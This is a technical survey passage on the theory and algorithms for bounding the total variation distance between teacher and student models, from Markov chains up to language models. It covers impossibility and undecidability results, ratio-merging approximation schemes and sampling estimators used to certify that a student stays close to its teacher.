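Daca and colleagues also prove that no procedure can reliably estimate the infinite-horizon distance from samples alone. Suppose a procedure can read any number of letters from both models, stops with probability 1, and outputs a 95% confidence interval for the distance that is shorter than 1, so it can't contain both 0 and 1. No such procedure is correct for every pair of chains, and the same holds for any confidence level above 50%.

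The proof starts with a student identical to its teacher, so the true distance is 0 and the procedure must output an interval containing 0 at least 95% of the time. Since the procedure always stops eventually, there is some number of letters, say 1,000, within which it stops and gives this correct answer with probability at least one half. Now replace the student with one that has τ = 0.001. Each string of 1,000 letters is at least 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135 times as likely as before, so the procedure still outputs an interval containing 0 with probability at least 0.5 × 0.135, or more than 6%. But the true distance is now 1, so the procedure is wrong more than 6% of the time, when it was supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. If the procedure reads more letters before stopping, a smaller τ leads to the same contradiction.

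This result applies only when the observer sees nothing but samples. Anyone who knows that the A/B student emits A with probability 0.6 can work out that the infinite-horizon distance is 1. Daca and colleagues also describe an exception for chains whose probabilities have, for example, at most two decimal digits. An observer can estimate each probability, round it to the nearest allowed value and recover the whole chain with high probability. Rounding doesn't help in practice with a language model, because its probabilities have much finer precision and every prefix has its own set of them.

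Weaker distances can be estimated from samples. One is the largest gap on any single prefix, which in the A/B example is 0.11, at the prefix AA. It doesn't approach 1 as trajectories get longer, but it is a very poor guide to how much the models differ on an event such as deleting a file, which can happen through an enormous number of trajectories. Daca and colleagues show that the distance can also be estimated if the events are restricted to those that an automaton of a fixed size can recognise. Their method goes through every automaton up to that size, and they call it naive.

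The restriction to small automata excludes exactly the events that push the distance to 1. Chen and Kiefer give two chains with distance 1 for which every event a finite automaton can recognise is either certain under both chains or certain under neither. The same argument works for the A/B pair. To separate such models completely, an observer has to keep a count that grows without limit.

### Thresholds that no algorithm can decide

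A developer who knows both chains completely might only want to know whether the distance between them is above some threshold. Deciding this is hard but possible if the chains stop within a bounded number of steps. Kiefer proves that without such a bound, no algorithm can decide it for every pair of chains, even if the chains eventually stop with probability 1.

The proof uses probabilistic automata, which move between states at random and therefore accept each word with some probability. By a classical result, no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether it accepts any word with probability above ½. Kiefer turns the automaton into two chains, a teacher and a student. At each step, each chain emits a random letter with probability ½ and otherwise stops with an end mark. The teacher's mark is "blank" or "plus" with equal probability. The student runs the automaton on its own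 letters as it emits them, and ends with "plus" if the automaton is in an accepting state and "minus" if it isn't.

After a word that the automaton accepts with probability a, the teacher ends with "plus" half the time and the student with probability a. If a is at most ½ for every word, the teacher is at least as likely as the student to produce any trajectory ending in "blank" or "plus", so the event "blank or plus" has the largest gap between their probabilities. The teacher's probability for this event is 1 and the student's is a number s that a computer can find quickly, so the distance is exactly 1 − s. If a is above ½ for at least one word, excluding that word followed by "plus" from the event widens the gap, so the distance exceeds 1 − s. An algorithm that could decide whether the distance exceeds 1 − s would therefore solve the problem about automata, which no algorithm can do.

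The distance can exceed 1 − s by an extremely small amount. With an alphabet of two letters, one word of length ten that the automaton accepts with probability 0.6 adds about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The shortest such word may be far longer, and no algorithm can bound its length in advance. The distance can therefore be undecidable and still possible to approximate, because an approximation with error 0.001 leaves out such rare words.

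Chen and Kiefer had already shown how to approximate the distance to any accuracy, even for trajectories that never end, but without a limit on the running time. For chains whose trajectories do end, Kiefer gives a method in PSPACE, which means its memory use is polynomial in the size of the chains and the number of digits of accuracy, although it may take exponential time. The method ignores trajectories longer than a cutoff, chosen so that the ignored trajectories have very little total probability. The cutoff can be exponential, so the computer generates trajectories without storing them and keeps only rounded values of their probabilities under the two models. Rounding can make the wrong model look more likely, but only where the two probabilities are almost equal, and such mistakes hardly change the distance. Kiefer did not know whether the method extends to trajectories that never end.

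Undecidability need not prevent a developer from certifying a model. If the true distance is 0.0997, an approximation with error 0.0001 is enough to prove that it is below 0.1. Only a distance of exactly 0.1 would leave the question open however precise the approximation, and the developer could then certify a bound of 0.1001 instead.

Kiefer's theorem covers deciding whether the distance is strictly above a threshold. The proof does not apply to deciding whether the distance is at least a threshold, because the distance in his construction is never below 1 − s, so the answer at that threshold is always yes. Kiefer listed the "at least" version as open in 2018, and it is unclear whether anyone has settled it since. One reason to expect it to be difficult is that Chen and Kiefer show that solving it would also solve the problem of deciding whether a sum of square roots reaches a given whole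 number, and nobody knows whether that problem is in NP.

### A fast test for distance 1

Although other thresholds are so difficult, Chen and Kiefer found a polynomial-time test for whether the distance between two known chains is exactly 1. It relies on the fact that the distance equals 1 minus the overlap, where the overlap at a finite horizon is the sum, over all trajectories, of the smaller of the two probabilities. In an example from Chen and Kiefer, the teacher emits a with probability ½ and b with probability ¼, and otherwise switches to emitting c forever. The student does the same with a and b exchanged. The trajectory "a, then only c" has probability 1/8 under the teacher and 1/16 under the student, so they overlap by at least 1/16 and their distance is at most 15/16. (This is the pair mentioned earlier with the irrational distance √2/4, or about 0.354.)

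The overlap survives because the two chains behave identically once they have emitted c. Chen and Kiefer prove that, in general, the distance is below 1 exactly when some sequence of labels can lead parts of the two models to a point after which they produce the same distribution forever. Searching all label sequences could take exponentially long, so their algorithm lists every pair of states that the two models can reach while emitting the same labels. For each teacher state, it then uses linear programming (the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints) to check whether some mixture of states that includes that state produces the same distribution as a mixture of the student states paired with it.

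For the A/B pair the test gives 1, since the two models never start to behave alike. The test would be of little use for language models, even if someone could list their states. Most answers end, and once both models have finished the same answer, they can no longer differ. If both can produce even one complete answer in common, the distance over complete answers is below 1, but it could still be 0.999.

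### Choosing the cut-off

The horizon should match the claim being certified. A developer who wants to bound how often the student fails at a task needs the distance over one task, even if the model will carry out a million. Over a million tasks, an observer might tell the student from the teacher with near certainty by a slight shift in word choice, but the developer would learn nothing from this about the failure rate per task. For an agent, the horizon has to include both observations and actions, up to the last action the certificate is meant to cover.

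The distance never falls when the horizon gets longer, as Chen and Kiefer point out, so an upper bound at 4,000 tokens also holds at 400. If the software stops every answer at 4,000 tokens, a horizon of 4,000 covers every answer in full. If there is no such limit, the developer can bound what the horizon leaves out. Suppose only one in a thousand of the teacher's answers runs past 4,000 tokens. Two answers that agree up to that point can differ later only if they are still unfinished, so the distance over complete answers is at most the distance at 4,000 tokens plus 0.001. Kiefer's approximation method leaves out very long trajectories for much the same reason.

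### Discounting instead of a cut-off

The alternative is to count all horizons but give the later ones less weight. Banse and colleagues study a distance of this type, the Cantor–Kantorovich distance. It starts from the Cantor distance between two individual trajectories, which depends only on where they first differ. With m possible labels, the Cantor distance is 1 if the trajectories differ at the first step, 1/m if they first differ at the second, 1/m² at the third, and so on. The Cantor–Kantorovich distance between two models is the smallest average Cantor distance over all couplings of their trajectories. Banse and colleagues prove that it equals a discounted sum of ordinary total variation distances:

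$$d(P,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{m-1}{m^{i}}\,\mathrm{TV}_i(P,Q)$$

Here TVᵢ is the distance at horizon i, and the weights add up to 1. With two letters the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which gives about 0.12 for the A/B pair. The first three steps account for 0.096 of this.

Small changes in a chain have small effects on this distance, which is not true of the infinite-horizon distance. If the states of the two chains can be matched so that their labels agree and their probabilities differ by at most δ, the discounted distance is at most mδ/(m − 1 + δ). For the A/B pair, with δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.18. Banse and colleagues suggest using the distance to compare a learned driving policy with a human expert, because it takes early behaviour into account and doesn't jump to 1 for tiny differences.

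It is also easy to approximate roughly. Stopping the sum after k steps gives a value that is too low by at most m⁻ᵏ, so with two letters, seven steps are enough for an error below 1%. But Banse and colleagues use the coin-flip chains described earlier to prove that computing either the full sum or the sum cut off at k steps exactly is #P-hard. They leave open whether any algorithm can compute the full sum exactly.

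To use the discounted distance in a certificate, we have to convert it back into a bound at a given horizon. Since the distance never falls as the horizon grows, every term from step n onwards contains a distance of at least TVₙ. The weights of those terms add up to 1/mⁿ⁻¹, and therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}_n(P,Q)\le m^{\,n-1}\,d(P,Q)$$

Language models have so many labels that this bound fails almost immediately. With the 151,643 tokens of the Qwen vocabulary and a discounted distance of one in a million, the bound is 0.15 at two tokens and about 23,000 at three, and a bound above 1 is useless. This happens because the sum gives the first token a weight of 0.999993, so two models that agree on the first token and on nothing afterwards would have a discounted distance below 0.00001.

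There is no need to use the number of labels as the base, however. Banse and colleagues note that the choice is arbitrary, and they used 2 in earlier work. They derive their bounds for base m, and the following extension is not in their paper. For any base b above 1, a first difference at step i costs 1/bⁱ⁻¹, and the same reasoning gives

$$d_b(P,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{b-1}{b^{i}}\,\mathrm{TV}_i(P,Q),\qquad \mathrm{TV}_n(P,Q)\le b^{\,n-1}\,d_b(P,Q)$$

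With b = 1.001, the factor at 500 steps is 1.001⁴⁹⁹, about 1.65. A discounted distance of 0.01 would guarantee a distance of at most 0.0165 over 500 tokens, which is good enough for a certificate.

The drawback is that later steps matter again. The error from stopping the sum after k steps is now 1.001⁻ᵏ, so reducing it to 1% takes about 4,600 steps instead of seven. The drift also returns, and the discounted distance for the A/B pair is about 0.91 with this base. A base of 1.001 works much like a horizon of around 1,000 tokens with a gradual cut-off, so the developer still has to decide how far ahead to look. Computing the discounted distance also requires distances at thousands of horizons, whereas a sharp cut-off requires only one.

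## Computing a guaranteed range for small, fully known chains

For two small chains with visible states and a fixed horizon, a computer can approximate the distance to within any chosen relative error. *On Deterministically Approximating Total Variation Distance* (Feng, Liu and Liu, 2023) gives an algorithm that does this without random sampling, so the range it produces is certain to contain the true distance. The algorithm tracks only the trajectories' likelihood ratios, so it doesn't have to go through every trajectory.

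### The likelihood ratio as a distribution

If the student produces the trajectory x at random, the likelihood ratio R = P(x)/Q(x) is a random number with a distribution of its own. The total variation distance is the average amount by which R falls short of 1:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\max(0,\,1-R)\big]$$

This equals the earlier sum because Q(x) − P(x) = Q(x)(1 − R) wherever the student's probability is larger, and the shortfall is zero everywhere else.

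We can therefore discard the trajectories and keep a table of the possible ratios, with the student's probability of each. Feng's 2023 talk *Approximating the total variation distance between two product distributions* compares two pairs of models. The first pair has two outcomes, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 under the teacher and 1/2 each under the student. The second has four, with probabilities 1/4, 1/12, 1/3 and 1/3 under the teacher and 3/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4 under the student. In both pairs the ratio is either 2/3 or 4/3, each with probability 1/2 under the student, so both distances are ½ × 1/3 = 1/6.

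When the steps are independent, the ratio of a trajectory is the product of the ratios of its letters, so the table can be built one step at a time.

### Four letters by hand

Suppose a teacher emits A with probability 0.6, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.7 at four successive steps, and B otherwise. The student emits A and B with equal probability at every step, perhaps because very coarse rounding has made the two probabilities equal. At the first step, the ratio of teacher to student probability is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for A and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for B. The second step multiplies this ratio by 1.1 for A or 0.9 for B, the third by 1.3 or 0.7, and the fourth by 1.4 or 0.6. All 16 trajectories are equally likely under the student, so the distance is the plain average of their shortfalls.

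After two steps there are four ratios: 1.32, 1.08, 0.88 and 0.72. The last two fall short of 1 by 0.12 and 0.28, so the distance is 0.4/4 = 0.1. After three steps there are eight ratios and the distance is 0.158, and after four steps there are sixteen and the distance is exactly 0.22885.

The table doubles in size at each step. If every step had the same bias, many of the products would be equal, as in the A/B example. But with different biases, a hundred steps can give 2¹⁰⁰ values, which is no better than listing the trajectories.

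The algorithm prevents this growth by merging ratios that are close together. After three steps there are eight ratios, and the table shows one way to merge them into five.

| Trajectories | Exact ratios | Merged ratio | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, ABA | 1.716, 1.404 | 1.56 | 2/8 |
| BAA | 1.144 | 1.144 | 1/8 |
| BBA, AAB | 0.936, 0.924 | 0.93 | 2/8 |
| ABB | 0.756 | 0.756 | 1/8 |
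| BAB, BBB | 0.616, 0.504 | 0.56 | 2/8 |

Each merged ratio is the teacher's total probability for the group divided by the student's. The fourth step now produces ten values instead of sixteen, and the computed distance is 0.227 instead of 0.22885.

The whole loss comes from the first row. If the fourth letter is B, the ratio 1.716 becomes 1.030 and 1.404 becomes 0.842, so only the second trajectory has a shortfall, of 0.158. After merging, both have the ratio 0.936 and a shortfall of 0.064, so the total drops to 0.128. The other merges lose nothing because the fourth letter leaves both ratios in each group on the same side of 1.

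### From the output to an upper bound

Merging can lower the distance but never raise it. Within a group, positive and negative differences between the two models may cancel, and the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. In terms of the judge who has to name the model, someone who learns only which group a trajectory belongs to can't do better than someone who sees the trajectory itself. For a chosen relative error ε, Feng and colleagues prove that the output d̂ is at least (1 − ε) times the true distance, and therefore

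$$\hat d\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\;\le\;\frac{\hat d}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The output is a lower bound on the distance, so a certificate must use the upper bound, which is the output divided by 1 − ε. If the output is 0.05 and ε is 10%, the distance is at most 0.0556.

The proof depends on how close two ratios must be before the algorithm merges them. When a ratio r is just below 1, its shortfall 1 − r is small, so even a slight change in r can be a large relative error in the shortfall. The algorithm therefore merges ratios below 1 only if their shortfalls differ by a factor of at most 1 + η, for some small η. Merging then moves r by at most η(1 − r). The average shortfall is the distance itself, so these movements average at most η times the distance. For ratios above 1, the same rule applies to 1/r. One round of merging thus lowers the final distance by at most η times the distance at the time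 of merging.

The groups in the table satisfy this rule with η = 0.5. The distance at that point was 0.158, so merging can have lost at most 0.079, and the true distance must lie between 0.227 and 0.306. The actual loss was 0.002, so the guarantee is very loose here.

For a relative error of ε over n steps, the algorithm sets η = ε/(2n) if the steps are independent and η = ε/(4n) if they form a chain. The errors of successive merges only add up, because a merged table is the exact table of a slightly altered teacher and student, and extending the original and altered models by the same later steps doesn't move them further apart.

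The intervals would become narrower without end as the ratio approaches 1, so the algorithm puts ratios extremely close to 1 into one last interval of fixed width on each side. This adds a small absolute error. To keep that error small relative to the true distance, the algorithm first computes a rough lower bound on the distance. For independent steps, this bound is the largest one-step distance, 0.2 in the example, and the true distance is at most n times as large. If the bound is zero, the models are identical and the distance is 0.

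### Chains, and the cost of the calculation

In a Markov chain, the ratio for the next step depends on the current state, so the algorithm keeps a separate table for each state and works backwards from the end. The table for state s lists the possible ratios for the rest of the trajectory from s. To build it, the algorithm takes the table of each possible next state s′, multiplies its ratios by the teacher's probability of moving from s to s′ divided by the student's, and weights the entries by the student's probability of that move. It then pools and merges the results. At the beginning of the trajectory, the algorithm uses the starting probabilities instead of the move probabilities.

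For q states, the running time is at most a constant times

$$\frac{q^2n^2}{\varepsilon}\,\log q\,\log\frac{n}{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}$$

For a controller with 100 states over 1,000 steps, a relative error of 10% and a true distance of 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹² operations. The interval widths that the proof requires raise the count to around 10¹⁴, which takes about a day at a billion operations a second. Several processors can share the work because the tables for different states at the same step are independent. The factor q² counts transitions, so if each state leads to only five others, the work falls by a factor of about twenty. Reducing the relative error from 10% to 1% makes the computation take roughly ten times as long.

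For a language model, the state is the whole prefix, and each prefix needs its own table. To certify three tokens of output with the Qwen vocabulary, a developer would have to run both models on all 23 billion two-token prefixes. Merging doesn't help, because it shrinks the tables without reducing their number. We can't merge the prefixes themselves, because two prefixes with the same likelihood ratio may have very different continuations.

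Hidden states cause a different problem, because the factor for the next letter depends on what the earlier letters imply about the hidden state. Suppose a student picks one of two coins at random at the start and uses it throughout, so that it emits A with probability 0.9 at every step or 0.1 at every step. After one A, the probability of another is 0.82, and after two it is 0.89, because each A makes the first coin more likely. In larger hidden chains, the probabilities of the hidden states can differ after every trajectory, and the algorithm would need a table for each set of probabilities.

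### Relative error for other kinds of model

The other known schemes with a relative guarantee also require special structure. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had already used the connection with knapsack problems to build a deterministic scheme for pairs like the four-letter example, where the student gives every trajectory the same probability. They extended it to students with a fixed number of different biases.

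Feng, Guo, Jerrum and Wang gave the first randomised scheme for any two models with independent steps, which Feng explains in the same talk. The scheme starts from the coupling that treats every step separately. In the four-letter example the one-step distances are 0.1, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.2, so under this coupling the two trajectories differ with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.419. The true distance is at least 1/n of this probability, so the scheme only has to estimate the ratio of the true distance to it, which lies between 1/n and 1 and is 0.547 here. About n/ε² random trajectories are enough, however small the distance is.

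*Linear time approximation of the TV distance between product distributions* (Anand, Benford and Guo, July 2026) reduced the running time from quadratic to linear in the number of steps. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the main algorithm from a single prompt, after the researchers had found a slower one. The algorithm chooses one of the two models with a fair coin flip, samples a trajectory from it, and updates the probability that the chosen model is the teacher after each step. Before each step, it calculates the expected gain in certainty about which model was chosen, and it adds up these gains. The total equals the distance on average, and its variance is at most the square of the distance. The proof of the variance bound relies on the steps being independent.

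When variables depend on one another in a network, the difficulty of approximating the distance depends on the network's structure. Feng, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Approximating the total variation distance between spin systems*, describe a 2024 scheme for Bayesian networks of small treewidth, which are close to being trees. Probabilities in such networks can be calculated exactly, and the scheme uses them to approximate the distance. Their own paper covers spin systems, in which each site of a network is in one of two states and influences its neighbours. They show that the ability to sample from these models and count approximately is enough to approximate the distance, under some further conditions. For one family in which neighbours repel each other, they identify a threshold beyond which no efficient scheme exists under standard assumptions, even for additive error.

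The same paper has a result that resembles the problem with hidden states, in which an observer sees only one site of the network. For some spin systems that are easy to sample from, approximating the distance between the models at that site to within a relative error is #P-hard, while approximating it to within an additive error is still feasible. The distance can be extremely small, and a relative approximation would give enough information to solve a counting problem.

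Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that approximating the distance between general Bayesian networks with a relative guarantee is NP-hard, even if every variable depends directly on at most two others. Any such approximation would have to detect whether the two models in the earlier example with the formula and the final bit are identical. A developer can still estimate the distance to within an additive error by sampling.

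### Mixtures and hidden states in 2026

Several papers in 2026 dealt with mixtures, which are models that choose one of several simple components at the start and follow it to the end. The student that secretly picks a coin is an example. In May, *On Computing Total Variation Distance Between Mixtures of Product Distributions* (2026) gave a randomised scheme for the distance between mixtures whose components have independent steps, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of components.

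*On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (Fu, 2026) gives a deterministic scheme that also covers mixtures of visible Markov chains. The scheme lists each trajectory's probabilities under all K components of the two models and merges trajectories whose lists are nearly proportional. When each model is a single chain, the list is (P(x), Q(x)), and two lists are proportional when their likelihood ratios are equal, so the scheme generalises ratio merging.

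This scheme is mainly of theoretical interest so far. Its running time is roughly q²n(n/ε)²ᴷ, or about 10²³ operations for the 100-state controller with K = 2. The older algorithm is far faster for such a pair, although its running time, unlike Fu's, also depends on the logarithm of the distance. Fu suggests hidden Markov models as a natural next step.

A randomised method may already reach them. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction*, Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues (2026) keep a small weighted sample of prefixes instead of the full set. After each step, they choose the sample so that it approximately preserves the sum of absolute values of every weighted combination of the component probabilities. The sample therefore remains valid whatever letters come next. The running time is polynomial in the number of components and the horizon, and they verified the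 proof for mixtures in the proof checker Lean.

The method also works for latent-variable grammars on a fixed tree, and more generally where each new step combines the earlier probabilities linearly. This includes hidden chains with a fixed horizon, because their running totals, one per hidden state, change linearly with each label. The method should therefore give a relative approximation for these chains in time polynomial in the number of states. This is consistent with Kiefer's hardness theorem, because the running time also grows with 1/ε. The certificate would hold with a stated confidence rather than with certainty, but the running time grows only logarithmically as the permitted failure probability shrinks, so 99.9999% confidence is practical. The method doesn't extend to language models, because their next-token probabilities are not a linear function of any short list of numbers.

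### Students that can have this certificate today

Merging suits students small enough to write out in full. A tabular policy, for example, lists the probability of each action in each state of its environment. If the environment's transition probabilities are also known, the policy and environment together form a visible chain, whose state consists of the environment's current state and the action taken. The transition probabilities are the same for teacher and student, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio, but they still determine how often each environment state arises.

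A decision-tree controller chooses its action through a series of yes/no tests on the current state. If the tree and the teacher are both deterministic and the trajectory records their actions, we can calculate the distance exactly. It is the probability of reaching a state within the horizon where the two choose different actions. They give the trajectory the same probability until they reach such a state, after which their trajectories can no longer match because the recorded actions differ.

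Probabilistic model checkers compute this kind of probability. The chance of reaching a set of states within k + 1 steps is 1 from inside the set. From any other state, it is the average chance of reaching the set within k steps from the next state. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents Tessa, a tool that runs this calculation on graphics processors. In the paper's running example, N professors answer a scheduling poll, and each is away, filling in the poll or done. Tessa computes the probability that all of them finish within a given number of steps. The chain has 3ᴺ states, which is 531,441 for 12 professors and about 4.8 million for 14, the most professors in the paper's scaling plot.

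For a chain of this size, a developer worried about one particular failure can compute its probability in the student directly, without the teacher. The distance is more useful when the certificate has to cover failures that nobody has listed, or too many failures to check one by one.

Computing the distance can take less computation when a system's parts are independent. In the professors example, the professors don't influence one another, so the likelihood ratio of the whole system is the product of N independent ratios, each from a three-state chain. To compare the model with a copy whose probabilities have been rounded, the merging algorithm could build N small tables and multiply them, without listing the 4.8 million states. This shortcut doesn't work for controllers whose parts interact.

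Larger systems need a finite abstraction first. For a robot that moves through continuous space, an engineer might divide the floor into cells and estimate the probabilities of moving between them. The algorithm then certifies the distance between two abstract chains, so extending the result to the robot requires a separate bound on the abstraction error. This error can be substantial because the robot's next move may depend on its exact position within a cell. The sequence of cells then comes from a process with hidden states, although the abstract chain treats the state as fully visible.

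## Estimating the distance between language models by sampling

The merging algorithm of Feng and colleagues needs a table for every state, and a language model has a state for every prefix. But a developer who can run both models and read their next-token probabilities can estimate the distance by sampling trajectories instead of enumerating states. A few hundred trajectories are enough for a rough estimate, regardless of their length.

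### The estimator

The merging algorithm relies on the distance being the average amount by which the likelihood ratio falls short of 1 over the student's trajectories. With the two models swapped, the average runs over trajectories that the teacher writes:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sum_x \max\big(0,\,P(x)-Q(x)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right)\right]$$

To estimate this average, the developer samples N trajectories from the teacher. For each one, the developer divides the student's probability by the teacher's and subtracts the result from 1. The developer then replaces negative values with zero and takes the mean of the N values as the estimate. Price and colleagues adapted this estimator to language models from a 2014 paper by Canonne and Rubinfeld.

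In the A/B example at three steps, the teacher writes each of the eight trajectories with probability 0.125.

| Trajectories | Number of them | Student's probability of each | Ratio of student to teacher | Term in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 1 | 0.216 | 1.728 | 0 |
| Two As | 3 | 0.144 | 1.152 | 0 |
| One A | 3 | 0.096 | 0.768 | 0.232 |
| BBB | 1 | 0.064 | 0.512 | 0.488 |

The exact distance is the average over all eight, (3 × 0.232 + 0.488)/8 = 0.148. Averaging over a sample of the teacher's trajectories gives roughly the same number.

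The probability of a long text is too small for a computer's ordinary number format, so the software should add up the logarithms of each model's next-token probabilities and exponentiate only the difference between the two totals. The probabilities must reflect the sampling settings, such as the temperature and any restriction to the most likely tokens. If the teacher picks a token that the student's settings exclude, the student's probability is zero and the term is 1.

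Trajectories sampled from the teacher can reveal failures that only the student has. Suppose the student prints a password in 2% of its answers and otherwise behaves exactly like the teacher, which never prints it. None of the sampled trajectories contains the password, but the student gives each of them 2% less probability than the teacher does, so every term is 0.02, and so is the estimate.

### How many trajectories are enough

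Every term lies between 0 and 1, and the trajectories are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of such numbers can stray from its expected value, then gives

$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{estimate}-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)|\ge\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so N must be at least ln(40)/(2ε²). That is 738 trajectories for an error of 0.05, 18,445 for 0.01 and about 1.84 million for 0.001. The number of trajectories needed doesn't depend on the horizon, because each term lies between 0 and 1 however long the trajectory is. Longer trajectories do take more compute to generate and score.

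A certificate only needs an upper bound, which takes slightly fewer trajectories. The factor of 2 in front of the exponential disappears, so 600 trajectories are enough for an error of 0.05 and 14,979 for an error of 0.01. The developer has to fix the number in advance, because adding trajectories until the bound looks good enough would make the stated confidence wrong.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when the distance is small. Numbers between 0 and 1 with an average near zero can't vary much, and a sharper version of the inequality uses this. If the observed average is m, the upper bound is the value d above m for which N times the KL divergence between a coin with heads probability m and one with heads probability d equals ln 20. With 18,445 trajectories and an average of 0.001, the sharper version lowers the upper bound from 0.010 to 0.0017.

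Estimating the distance by sampling is consistent with the #P-hardness results, which concern far finer accuracy. Each additional correct digit requires a hundred times as many trajectories.

Kiefer's sampling method for hidden chains of bounded length uses a slightly different estimator. It draws trajectories from both models and only checks which model makes each one more likely. The distance is 1 minus two shares: the share of the teacher's trajectories that are more likely under the student, and the share of the student's trajectories that are at least as likely under the teacher. In the A/B example at three steps, these shares are 0.5 and 0.352, so the distance is again 0.148. Kiefer's bound requires 3,506 trajectories from each model for an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, partly because a yes/no answer contains less information than the size of the ratio.

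### The cost with exact probabilities

Price and colleagues count the queries an estimator needs. In one query, the developer gives a model any prefix and learns something about the next token. If each query returns the exact next-token probabilities, estimating the distance to within ε for answers of n tokens takes on the order of n/ε² queries, because the estimator samples and scores on the order of 1/ε² answers. For answers of 500 tokens and an error of 0.05, the teacher writes 369,000 tokens and the student scores the same number.

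They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, however cleverly it chooses its prefixes. In their construction, both models write zeros and ones. The first bits are random and select one of many blocks, say a million. Within a block, both models write the same hidden sequence of bits up to the last one. In some blocks, both models choose the last bit at random, with equal odds of 0 and 1. In the others, one model always ends with 0 and the other with 1. The distance between the models is the share of blocks of this second kind.

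Estimating a share to within ε takes about 1/ε² blocks, as in an opinion poll. Examining each block takes about n queries, because the disagreement is visible only at the end of the path and each query reveals at most about one more bit of the path. The total is about n/ε² queries, the same number the estimator uses.

### The cost with samples only

Some services return text but no probabilities. If a service returns only complete answers, estimating the distance is infeasible in general. Kumar, Meel and Pote (2023), in *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning*, recall that even testing whether two distributions over strings of n bits are equal can take about 2^(n/2) complete samples. For a hundred bits, that is about 10¹⁵ samples.

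Estimation is much easier if the service will continue from any prefix the developer chooses, because the developer can draw the next token many times from the same prefix and use the frequencies as estimates of the probabilities. Kumar and colleagues do this for strings of bits. At each position, they draw until the string's next bit has come up a set number of times, then multiply the estimated probabilities to estimate the probability of the whole string. A very unlikely bit would take too long to come up, so they first mix a little randomness into the model's next-bit probabilities, which changes the distance only slightly. Their method takes about n³/ε⁵ draws. For a vocabulary of m tokens, Price and colleagues give the number of draws as n³m/ε⁵.

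Price and colleagues avoid the extra randomness with a different formula for the distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\frac12(P+Q)}\left[\frac{|P(x)-Q(x)|}{P(x)+Q(x)}\right]$$

Here each trajectory comes from the teacher or the student with equal probability. The term still lies between 0 and 1, and errors in P(x) and Q(x) that are small compared with P(x) + Q(x) change it only slightly, even if one of the two probabilities is tiny.

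Suppose at most K different tokens can follow any prefix. The errors in the n estimated probabilities accumulate along the trajectory, so keeping the total error near ε takes about nK/ε² draws at each prefix. With n prefixes per trajectory and 1/ε² trajectories, the estimate requires about n²K/ε⁴ draws in total.

Multilevel Monte Carlo reduces this to n²K/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. It scores many trajectories roughly, with few draws per prefix, and then corrects the average using smaller batches. It scores each trajectory in a batch at two levels of precision and averages the differences. Each level doubles the number of draws per prefix but needs half as many trajectories as the previous level, so every level uses about the same total number of draws.

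Their lower bound for this kind of access is nK/ε² queries, again ignoring logarithms. The proof uses two models that write a "stay" token with probability 1 − 1/n at each step. Otherwise, each model draws one token from its own distribution over K − 1 tokens and then writes only "stay" until the end. A query returns a draw from this distribution with probability 1/n. Comparing two unknown distributions over about K tokens takes on the order of K/ε² draws, ignoring logarithms, so the total is on the order of nK/ε² queries.

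The bounds therefore differ by a factor of n, which is 500 for a 500-token answer. As of November 2026, nobody seems to have closed this gap. The closest result is for strings of bits. Adar (2025), in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, gives a method for estimating the probability of one string from about n²/ε² draws and proves that this is the best possible. According to Price and colleagues, Adar's approach can estimate the distance from about n²/ε⁴ draws. Adar's lower bound applies only to estimating the probability of a single string, so estimating the distance might take fewer draws. A method that needs far fewer would probably have to avoid estimating the probabilities of trajectories one at a time.

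Estimating the distance is easier if the developer can get exact probabilities from one of the models, for instance when the teacher runs in-house and an outside company serves the student. Price and colleagues note that only the other model then needs repeated draws. For this case, *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) gives a method that takes about n² draws for strings of n bits.

Tests suggest that the difference between sampling and reading probabilities is as large in practice as in theory. On an artificial pair of models with a known distance, Price and colleagues needed about 600 times as many queries with samples as with exact probabilities to reach a typical error of 0.05. When they compared two ways of running a real language model, half of the 500-token trajectories contained a token with a probability of about 0.0008 or less. A simple estimator with 250,000 draws per trajectory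 returned only 0.16 for a distance of 0.586. Such an underestimate is unsafe for a certificate because it makes the models appear closer than they are. The error probably arises because a token that never comes up has an estimated probability of zero under both models, so the estimator counts no difference for the whole trajectory.

### Noisy probabilities

Many services return probabilities, but the values vary slightly between requests for the same prefix. One cause is that the software processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the rounding. Price and colleagues describe this noise by its relative standard deviation σ and assume that the readings are independent and correct on average.

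Even harmless noise inflates the estimated distance if the developer ignores it. Suppose each token's log-probability has an independent error with standard deviation 0.019, about the noise that Price and colleagues measured in one set-up. Over 500 tokens, two readings of the same model's total log-probability would typically differ by about 0.6, and the model's estimated distance from itself would be about 0.23 instead of zero. Averaging a hundred readings at each prefix would reduce this estimate to about 0.02.

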